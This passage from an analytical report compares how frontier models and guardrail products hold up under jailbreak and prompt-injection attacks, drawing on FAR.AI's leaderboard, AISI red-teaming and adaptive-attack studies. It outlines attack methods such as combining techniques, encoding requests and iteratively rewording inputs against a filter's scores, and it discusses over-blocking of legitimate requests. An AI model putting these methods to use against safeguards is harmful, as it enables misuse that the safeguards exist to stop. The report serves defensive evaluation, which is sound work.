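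Comparing the help a jailbreak gives with what is available elsewhere is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it would be dangerous as a general excuse for not fixing them. Two developers with equally weak models could each say that their own jailbreaks add nothing because the other's model gives the same help, and neither would fix anything. The Forum does say that a rating of 0 doesn't make a jailbreak harmless or mean that developers should ignore it.

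The premise can also fail in the other direction, since a model that doesn't refuse may still give useless answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) called this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". Checking thousands of weapons recipes would be unsafe, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke the models. They answered, but some jailbreaks reduced their accuracy by as much as 92%.

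If the tax were always that high, a high attack success rate would exaggerate the danger. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time without a jailbreak and 80% of the time with one. The chance of getting all ten right falls from 60% to 11%. A novice who can't tell which steps are wrong would usually fail, even though the judge might count every answer as a successful attack.

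However, the tax seems to vanish as models become more capable, according to Timm and colleagues' summary of *Jailbroken frontier models retain their capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Cunningham's tests on Claude Opus 4 showed that the size of the loss also depends on the jailbreak method. An attacker who can choose will use the method that reduces accuracy the least.

Developers therefore shouldn't subtract a fixed jailbreak tax from their risk estimates. They can measure the tax for each successful attack by applying the same jailbreak to difficult but harmless questions and comparing the model's accuracy with and without it. FAR.AI hasn't yet done this, and its scores don't measure whether the harmful answers were correct. It plans to add more capability tests to later versions of the leaderboard.

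## How hardened frontier models fare under outside attack

Two outside testers have attacked the safeguards of leading models and reached different results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. In July 2026, FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, because the two organisations attacked in different ways and at different times.

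### How FAR.AI built its attacks

FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four developers through the programming interfaces they offer to customers. The first round, in the week of 29 June, included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Two weeks later, FAR.AI added three newer models: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

The testers drew their attacks from a collection of 67 techniques, most of which they combined with others. Timm and colleagues sort the collection by function: 23 techniques can carry a harmful request on their own, 21 add supporting material around it, 17 change its form (for example, by encoding it), and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. Most of the ideas came from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The team usually rewrote them because developers patch the exact wording of popular jailbreaks.

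Software then assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. The red teamer had to use all 23 request-carrying techniques equally and didn't tailor the attacks to any model or type of harm, so an expert attacking a single target could probably do better.

The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half make a harmful purpose clear. The other half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use for anyone, which avoids most of the dual-use problem. Outside experts reviewed this second half and disagreed most about the chemistry and explosives requests. FAR.AI also asked the models to label every request as harmful or safe. Grok 4.5 labelled 359 harmful, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 labelled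 all 360 harmful, if a blocked question counts as a "harmful" label. A model that answers one of these requests under a jailbreak would therefore usually have labelled the same request harmful without the jailbreak.

Running every combination on every request would take 540,000 attempts per model, so FAR.AI used a filter with three stages. For each model and domain, it did the following:

1. Try each combination on 8 requests, and keep those that work on at least 4.
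2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests, and keep those that work on at least 12.
3. Run the rest on all 72 requests, and count a combination as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54, or 75%.

A combination that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so the filter saves money without losing many good jailbreaks. The automated judge misses almost a quarter of real successes, which is a bigger reason to suspect that the final counts are too low.

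### No universal jailbreaks for two models, hundreds for the others

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |

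A combination counts as successful in this table if it is universal in at least one of the five domains. 77% of the expert's combinations succeeded against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. Knowing which techniques usually work made an attack about 12 times as likely to succeed against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. The dollar figures come from the random search, so an experienced attacker would probably spend less on queries.

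The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) adds up the results of the two searches and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Each is a different combination drawn from the same 67 techniques, so one repair might stop dozens of them. The counts are good evidence that the safeguards are weak, but they are little help in estimating how much work the repairs would take.

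FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the clean results aren't limited to a single release. The number of expert-built biological jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's models fell from 10 with Grok 4.3 to 0 with Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many jailbreaks as its predecessor or more.

A test without jailbreaks would have missed most of these differences. FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if the judge flagged any of the ten replies. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. These figures alone would make Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol look equally safe.

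### What the leaderboard leaves out

FAR.AI used only static attacks, gave the models no tools and didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. It also kept some of its attacks out of the test, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Grok and Gemini still failed, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might do worse against an adaptive attacker or as agents that can run commands.

FAR.AI checked whether the harmful answers contained relevant, actionable detail, but not whether they were correct, so some of the jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini may be less dangerous than they look. This can't explain the whole gap between the models, though, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave too few detailed answers for any combination to qualify.

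The leaderboard also includes no harmless requests, so a developer could do well on it by blocking too much. Fable 5's interface blocked all 360 plain requests before the model wrote anything. A good filter would do that, but so would an overcautious one that also blocked chemistry students' legitimate questions.

An episode in June 2026 suggests that Anthropic does give something up for this security. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic took it offline. According to the security company F5, Anthropic argued that a narrow, non-universal jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a widely used model. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests.

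FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later, so its result applies to the model with the newly added protection. The episode also shows that a model with no known universal jailbreak can still have narrower ones, and that a government may take those seriously.

### The Minimal Standard and the companies' replies

FAR.AI published its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* alongside the results. Version 1.0 asks developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested types reliably produces actionable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber attacks. Developers can choose their own defences. FAR.AI recommends five measures:

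- monitoring the model's reasoning
- monitoring its internal activations
- separate filters on inputs and outputs
- training the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's
- testing combinations of jailbreak techniques as well as single ones

The case for the standard is that two developers already stop these attacks in commercial products. If a third developer's model fails, the reason isn't that stopping them is technically impossible. A pass is much less informative than a failure, because the model may still be vulnerable to attacks that FAR.AI left out.

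This reasoning is convincing about what is possible, but less convincing about how quickly a developer could do it. Anthropic put its first Constitutional Classifiers into a product in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with layered defences in July. Each had about a year of practice by the time of FAR.AI's test. A newer company can copy the published methods, but it would still need time to find the gaps in its own version.

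Terms such as "reasonable" and "easily discovered" are also open to interpretation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, but a purchasing department would need to know how many failures to accept. Because FAR.AI gives developers the unredacted report, a developer could also train its model against the 67 techniques, and the model could pass without becoming much more resistant to new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard regularly, which should make that strategy less effective.

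Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. FAR.AI does count jailbreaks without rating the damage each could do. However, every jailbreak in the count produced actionable answers to at least three quarters of the requests in one of the five domains, so they are hard to dismiss as trivial. Differences in severity also don't explain why the same combinations failed against two competitors.

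Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

The strong results apparently surprised some experts. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, describes him as fairly pessimistic until recently about defences against this kind of misuse.

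### Ten minutes, then seven hours

AISI tests safeguards with the companies that build them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. This partly fills the gap in FAR.AI's evidence by showing that at least some jailbreaks barely reduce the quality of a model's answers.

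Finding these jailbreaks now takes longer, at least for some systems. AISI had an expert look for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two leading systems released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes for the older system, because a publicly known method worked. The newer one took more than 7 hours, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

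The roughly 40-fold difference comes from a single pair of systems, which AISI doesn't name and which may have come from different developers. Another expert might have needed two hours or twenty to jailbreak the second one. The result is good evidence that a developer can make a model much harder to jailbreak, but it doesn't show how fast the industry is progressing.

AISI reportedly took about six hours to jailbreak an OpenAI model in 2026. This is close to the earlier seven hours, but the models differ and the requests may differ too, so the similar times don't show that defences have stopped improving. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

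### Why biology is better defended than other domains

The same model can be hard to jailbreak for one purpose and easy for another. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI describes a model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harms. Davies attributes the gap to the developers' investment in defending against a narrow set of requests. A difference in general ability can't explain it, because both times are for the same model.

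FAR.AI's results fit this explanation. Its random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four leading models, including the two that failed in every other domain. In the table below, "cost" is FAR.AI's estimate of the cost of finding the first universal jailbreak, and "blocked" is the share of plain requests that the interface rejected before the model could answer.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked |
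|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | None found | 82% | None found | 99% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a much lower figure for Grok's cyber safeguards, $24, but this is the average cost of all the jailbreaks found, not the cost of the first one.

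Both interfaces blocked most biological requests outright, which probably helped, but early blocking can't be the whole explanation. Grok blocked 39% of the chemical requests and was still the cheapest to jailbreak in that domain. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only about 1% of them at this stage, yet none of the combinations became a universal jailbreak, so its later layers must have provided most of its protection.

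AISI gives two reasons for the unevenness. Developers may build a monitor for only one category of harm, and a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying honest customers. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but programmers often ask about software vulnerabilities. Protection can also be uneven within a category. AISI found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

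A client should therefore look for results on the misuse it is worried about. A bank that wants to stop its assistant from helping fraudsters, for example, learns very little from the five hours Davies's team spent on biology.

### Why a more capable model isn't always more robust

AISI found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their robustness to attack. It compared their scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The $R^2$ was 0.097, meaning that differences in GPQA score accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

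Extra capability can help the attacker. If a model can decode messages that its filter can't, the attacker can use that code to get messages past the filter. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into building and testing its defences.

The comparison includes developers who invest very different amounts in safeguards, so it doesn't show whether a more capable model would be safer if the investment were equal. But buyers usually have to choose among developers, and they can't treat a high capability score as a sign of good safeguards.

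The differences between developers also appear in other tests. F5 (2026) added 16 models to its security index in August. Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, the same two extremes as in FAR.AI's test.

### How "none found" and "always found" fit together

FAR.AI used the same fixed attacks on every model to find out whether cheap, widely available techniques still work. AISI instead wanted to know whether a skilled team could break a particular system, so its experts kept working until they succeeded.

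Suppose a model blocks everything that FAR.AI can build from its 67 techniques but has a weakness that none of them exploits. All 1,500 combinations will fail, and so would a million more built from the same techniques. An expert who studies the model's replies may still find the weakness in an afternoon. AISI would then be correct to report a universal jailbreak, even though FAR.AI had correctly reported none.

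The $14,200 figure applies only to a random search with FAR.AI's tools. If an expert charged $200 an hour, the seven hours in AISI's harder test would cost about $1,400. AISI ran that test on a different model, so this isn't an estimate for Fable 5, but it shows that an expert attack could cost much less than a random search.

The testers also had different access. FAR.AI used the interfaces available to customers, while AISI worked with the developers' cooperation. A real attacker risks losing accounts, which an invited tester normally doesn't, so AISI's hours may understate how long the same work would take an equally skilled criminal.

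The two sets of results also cover different models. AISI's report covers systems released up to October 2025, before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol existed. Its statement about every system it had tested therefore doesn't prove that those two can be jailbroken, but its February result makes it unwise to assume they can't.

The result a developer should rely on depends on the attacker it is defending against. FAR.AI's test is a reasonable guide to how a model will fare against someone who copies jailbreaks from forums and gives up when they fail. AISI's record is the better guide for a patient expert or a well-funded group, and in that case the developer should assume that a jailbreak exists.

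AISI still thinks hardening is worthwhile against determined attackers because it delays misuse. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so poorly protected models will eventually be able to do what only the leading models can do now. If the leading models are hard to misuse in the meantime, defenders have time to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. A safeguard can therefore be valuable if it delays widespread misuse by a year, even if an expert can defeat it in a day.

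### Tests of newer models

FAR.AI promised to update its leaderboard with each major release, but in mid-November *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave only the July results, which don't cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes some newer models, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons from each of 54 models. The attempts use one or several messages. The estimates for Gemini 4 Neon, in a report dated 18 November 2026, were 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. The estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical misuse.

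These figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's to measure progress. Gray Swan counts a single harmful answer as a failure, while FAR.AI requires one jailbreak to work on 75% of a domain's requests. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI's safeguards have become worse since GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between Gemini and GPT is fairer because it uses the same test for both, and the two rank in the same order as in July.

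A single attempt is also a weak test. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would break Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards about 59% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's about 19%. The true figures are probably lower, as they were in the injection tests on Claude Opus 5, but they will be well above the single-attempt rates if persistence helps attackers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also develops benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose models it tests.

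OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" and says it strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. These are the developer's own claims. AISI published a test of the model in September, but it measured how often the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, which doesn't show how well it resists jailbreaks.

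SpaceXAI may have improved its safeguards since July. Grok 4.5 entered F5 Labs' index in last place, but a later edition ranks Grok 4.7 High third, with a score of 93.31, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Scores also move when F5 Labs changes its attacks, but that is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Only a repeat of FAR.AI's test would show whether the hundreds of combinations that worked on Grok 4.5 still work.

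Google's results differ sharply between jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. According to iAfrica, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the most resistant models in Gray Swan's injection tests, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. Anthropic's models were close behind. Google's training against injections may have worked, but a business that chose Gemini for its resistance to injection would still need to check how it handles jailbreak attempts by users.

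NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on Gray Swan's test, where attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time. Alice announced a 41-point gain for AI21's hardened version of this model. A gain of that size on Gray Swan's test would still have left attackers succeeding about 53% of the time.

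## How guardrail products and published defences fare under attack

A business that builds on someone else's model usually can't retrain it, so it buys a guardrail or adopts a defence from a research paper. Sellers and researchers tend to cite a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks as evidence that these defences work. That rate is often a poor predictor of how a defence performs against attacks designed to defeat it.

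### How a defence can pass a fixed test and still fail

Suppose a filter gives each input a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. It blocks all 200 attacks on a public list because each scores above 0.9. An attacker rewords one of them and sees the score fall to 0.8. He rewords that version and gets 0.7. After a few more rounds, the score is 0.4 and the attack gets through. Testing the filter on the list did not show how few rounds he would need.

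*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks that used this kind of feedback. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks broke all twelve defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The automated attacks repeatedly propose new inputs, score how close each came to working, and use the best to propose the next batch. Against AI agents, the team had one language model rewrite earlier attempts and another rate the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario. In a second version, the attacking model also learned from its scores through reinforcement learning, and it started with the methods section of the paper describing the defence it was attacking.

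Seven of the defences faced the same search attack on AgentDojo, the set of office-style tasks that Chen's group used for Meta-SecAlign. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, only change the prompt, by marking off parts of the text or repeating the user's request. Four are separate detectors, including Google's commercial filter, Model Armor. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request, and treats any action that recurs as the work of an injected instruction. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

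| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
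| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard appear perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard also holds up best against the adaptive attack, but the agent completes only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Several of the other defences are barely better than no defence, even against the fixed attack.

A defence can also look effective because the underlying model already resists the attack. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence. A vendor who tested a guardrail on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack could truthfully advertise an attack success rate of zero even if the guardrail did nothing. Similarly, the fixed attack succeeded only 1% of the time against Spotlighting paired with Meta-SecAlign, but it succeeded only 5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign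 alone.

The other five defences did no better. Chen and colleagues had reported a 2% attack success rate for Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo, but the search attack raised it to 96%. Two other defences that rely on training, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed in every case the team tried. RPO, which optimises a protective prompt against known jailbreaks, let through 98% of attacks. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading suspicious text. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but an attack got past the check and made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy.

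Keeping MELON's design secret helped a little. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked. An attacker could learn this by reading the MELON paper.

### What the twelve results leave open

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking all twelve defences by these rates. They mostly tested each defence as its original paper did, so a 98% jailbreak rate against RPO and a 96% injection rate against Meta-SecAlign measure different things. Comparing rows within the table above is safer, but the search attack's results varied a lot from run to run, and the AgentDojo figures come from a subset of 80 samples.

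The team also left out one promising family of defences. In "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so an injected instruction can't add a new action. The attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read a document before it knows what to do next. A business whose agent does routine work might accept that restriction. Like limiting where a hospital's assistant may send records, fixing the plan in advance doesn't depend on the model or a filter recognising an attack.

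The twelve defences also didn't include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The results are a good reason to doubt any defence tested only against fixed attacks, but they don't provide a failure rate for systems the team didn't attack.

### What human attackers added

Nasr and colleagues report that participants in an online contest beat all 40 challenges. More than 500 people took part, competing for $20,000 in prizes. Without being told whether a defence was present, they wrote injections by hand, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded, and tried again.

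People and the search attack both attempted the same 29 scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. However, this compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the search attack. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search attack beat the other two. An organisation that can afford only one attacker might therefore do about as well with good software as with a good person, but a crowd would probably find things that both miss.

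Most individual submissions failed, even in scenarios that the crowd eventually beat. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON lowered the success rate for five of the six models in that challenge, whereas the rate was higher with PromptGuard for five of six models. That probably doesn't mean that PromptGuard helps attackers, since different people may have entered the two challenges, or the same people may have improved between them. Still, MELON seems to have made each attempt much less likely to succeed, which the summary that everything broke leaves out.

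### Would a real attacker get this many attempts?

A vendor could object that no criminal gets 800 free queries, a live view of the agent's reasoning and the filter's own confidence scores, and this is a fair objection to parts of the study. Nasr and colleagues fed the detectors' scores back to the search attack and assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all rather than how much effort it takes to break.

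The objection is stronger for indirect prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Someone who plants an instruction in an email usually can't see what the victim's agent did with it, and a run of strange emails may alert the victim. A person attempting a jailbreak sees every reply and can keep trying until the provider closes the account.

But the searches that succeeded usually took far fewer than 800 queries, with a median between 13 and 110 for each combination of defence and model. Attackers can also download PromptGuard or the Protect AI detector, refine an attack privately, and send the victim only the final version. Some of these attacks will fail because the victim's instructions and tools differ from those in the attacker's test setup.

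An attacker with many targets doesn't need a high success rate. If an injection works on 0.4% of the agents that read it, an attacker who emails it to 5,000 businesses can expect about 20 successes. The same rate is a serious obstacle for an attacker targeting one particular company.

A filter that stops only careless attackers can therefore still be worth buying, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have this limited value. But such a filter doesn't justify giving an agent access to payments or private records, which a patient attacker would target.

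### Guardrail models on prompts they had not seen

New kinds of request may be enough to get past a guardrail, even if the attacker hasn't adapted them to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

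Accuracy here counts both harmful prompts blocked and harmless ones allowed. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A filter that allowed everything would therefore score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points caused only by the different mix of prompts.

Young's totals make it possible to estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught in each set, if one assumes that it treated harmless prompts equally well in both:

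| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | about 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |

LlamaGuard's 26-point drop in accuracy almost disappears after accounting for the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in each set. It caught few harmful prompts in either set, and it scored higher on the public one because it let more harmless prompts through. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real and need another explanation.

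Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the models' training data (contamination). That is plausible, because developers look for this kind of material to train guardrails, and some of the jailbreaks have been online since 2022. A model that had memorised the prompts would do well on the test without learning to recognise harm. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination.

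Many of the new prompts also present a request as research or business, whereas most of the public ones are openly harmful. A guardrail could fail on the new prompts simply because they are harder. Testing Qwen3Guard on fresh prompts written in the blunt style of the public ones could separate this explanation from memorisation. If it still caught about 90% of them, memorised test questions could not be the main cause of its drop.

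Some of the labels are also doubtful. Young's examples of attacks include a customer asking for a late refund after a bereavement, and a request to explain how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. A shop might want its assistant to refuse the refund, but a guardrail trained to detect weapons advice and hate speech should not be expected to block the request. Annotators agreed closely on the labels for the new prompts, so they shared a standard, but the guardrails' developers may have had a different one in mind. With only 145 new prompts, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

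Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, which would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Its catch rate was similar on both prompt sets, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each and failed to mark about a third of the harmless ones as safe. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it, sometimes producing the content it should have flagged. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6% of its responses. A buyer should look directly at the catch rate on new prompts, since a guardrail whose catch rate drops only slightly can still miss many harmful prompts.

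### Security, cost and usefulness together

A guardrail that catches more attacks may also slow every answer or block more honest users. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured all three effects in their review *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). They tested nine guardrails in thirteen versions against nine jailbreak methods, on two older open models.

On Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average without a guardrail. The best guardrail, GuardReasoner, reduced this to 13.5%, while another method, SmoothLLM, raised it to 30.3%. On Vicuna 13B, a model with much weaker refusals, GuardReasoner reduced the average from 64.9% to 15.6%. A guardrail that greatly reduces successful attacks on a model with weak refusals may therefore add much less to one that already refuses well.

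The averages also obscure the results for X-Teaming, the attack that matters most, which holds a conversation over several turns and adapts to the replies. It succeeded 91% of the time against the unprotected Llama model and more than 90% of the time against eleven of the thirteen versions with guardrails. GradientCuff reduced the success rate on Llama to 64%, but it made little difference on Vicuna, where X-Teaming succeeded 93% of the time.

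GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes it one of the slowest guardrails in the study and the one that uses the most memory. Others reduce usefulness more by blocking harmless prompts. One version of SelfDefend blocked 22.1% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious. WildGuard wrongly blocked more than 10% of those prompts when it read only the request, but fewer than 5% when it also read the answer. Reading the answer adds a longer delay, because WildGuard has to wait for the model to finish.

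Wang and colleagues combine five measures into one score: two for security, two for computing cost and one for false alarms. PromptGuard comes first, largely because it needs almost no time or memory. The version of GuardReasoner with the lowest attack success comes last. Averaging only the scores for attack success and false alarms moves the other version of GuardReasoner from eleventh place to first. This second ranking should matter to a bank that can afford the hardware, while a small company with a busy chatbot may prefer the original ranking.

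### Filters on three cloud platforms

Many businesses use the filter their cloud provider supplies. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares three of these filters without naming them. The researchers put the same model behind each filter, chose the strictest settings, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 published jailbreaks. They finished before 10 March 2025, so the filters have probably changed since.

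| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked by input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by input filter | Harmful answers let through by output filter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 | 1 of 1,000 | 5 |
| 2 | 112 of 123 | 6 of 1,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 114 of 123 | 131 of 1,000 | 6 |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts, which is a poor trade. However, 95 of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked were mathematics questions, so a company whose customers never ask about mathematics would see far fewer false positives. The false-positive rate depends on which harmless prompts are tested, just as an attack success rate depends on which attacks are used.

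The output filters had little to do, because the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks. That left only 14 cases for comparing the filters, too few to rank Platform 1 above Platform 3. It also explains how Platform 1 could miss so many jailbreaks at the input stage with limited consequences. Unit 42 counts 51 misses, of which five produced a harmful answer. (The 65 blocked and 51 missed add up to 116, and the article doesn't account for the other seven.)

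The jailbreaks came from JailbreakBench, one of the public sets in Young's test. The platforms' developers could have trained on them, and nobody adapted an attack to any of the filters. The blocking rates for all three platforms are therefore probably higher than they would be against new or tailored attacks.

### Who ran the test

Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits if readers conclude that their cloud provider's filter isn't enough. Its comparison hides the providers' names, which removes the temptation to embarrass a particular rival but also prevents buyers from using the ranking. DKnownAI has a more direct conflict of interest because it compared its own guardrail with those of AWS, Azure and Lakera.

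Companies that sell tests have an interest in reporting bad results. Mindgard, a spin-out from Lancaster University, launched a guardrail-testing product called GuardBuster in June 2026. *Mindgard launches GuardBuster to test AI guardrails* (Salivio, 2026) reports the company's claim that guardrails which do well on known benchmarks fail against adaptive attackers, but gives no failure rates or other evidence for it. The claim is probably right, because Nasr and colleagues found the same thing and published their numbers.

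| Source | Interest in the result | Adaptive attackers | Cost to harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Several work for AI laboratories | Yes, software and people | Tasks completed |
| Wang and colleagues | Several also created SelfDefend | Some of the nine attacks | False positives |
| Young | None apparent | No | False positives |
| Unit 42 | Parent company sells AI security | No | False positives |
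| Mindgard, as reported by Salivio | Sells guardrail tests | Claimed | Not reported |

A tester's stake in a result doesn't make it wrong, and results that go against the tester's interest deserve extra trust. Nasr's team, which included several people from Google DeepMind, reported that Google's Model Armor failed 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues reported a poor false-positive rate for their own SelfDefend.

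A vendor can also bias a comparison without making up results. Young found that the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template used to present the same prompts. A competitor could choose the worst template and truthfully report the lower figure. The vendor could also write the attacks after seeing what its own product blocks, or set its own filter to be strict and leave out the harmless prompts that would show how often it blocks legitimate requests.

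A credible comparison would rule out these options. The tester would have no stake in any of the products and would let each vendor approve its own product's configuration before the test. The tester would also keep the prompts secret until afterwards, so that nobody could train on them. A fixed list of prompts wouldn't be enough, even if it were secret, so skilled attackers would also get the same time and number of attempts against each product. The report would give the attack success rate alongside the false-positive rate on harmless prompts that resemble the buyer's real traffic.

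### Testing a paid engagement before and after

The same standard applies to hardening services. Alice reports a 41-point gain for AI21, and HiddenLayer reports an 80% reduction in critical vulnerabilities, but neither company supports its figure with an independent before-and-after test.

A client could commission the missing test fairly easily. The client would keep a copy of the system from before the hardening work and give a second firm both the original and hardened versions, without saying which is which. The second firm would attack each version with the same people, software and budget, and send both the same harmless requests to check for over-refusal. The main difficulty is cost, since every attack has to run twice.

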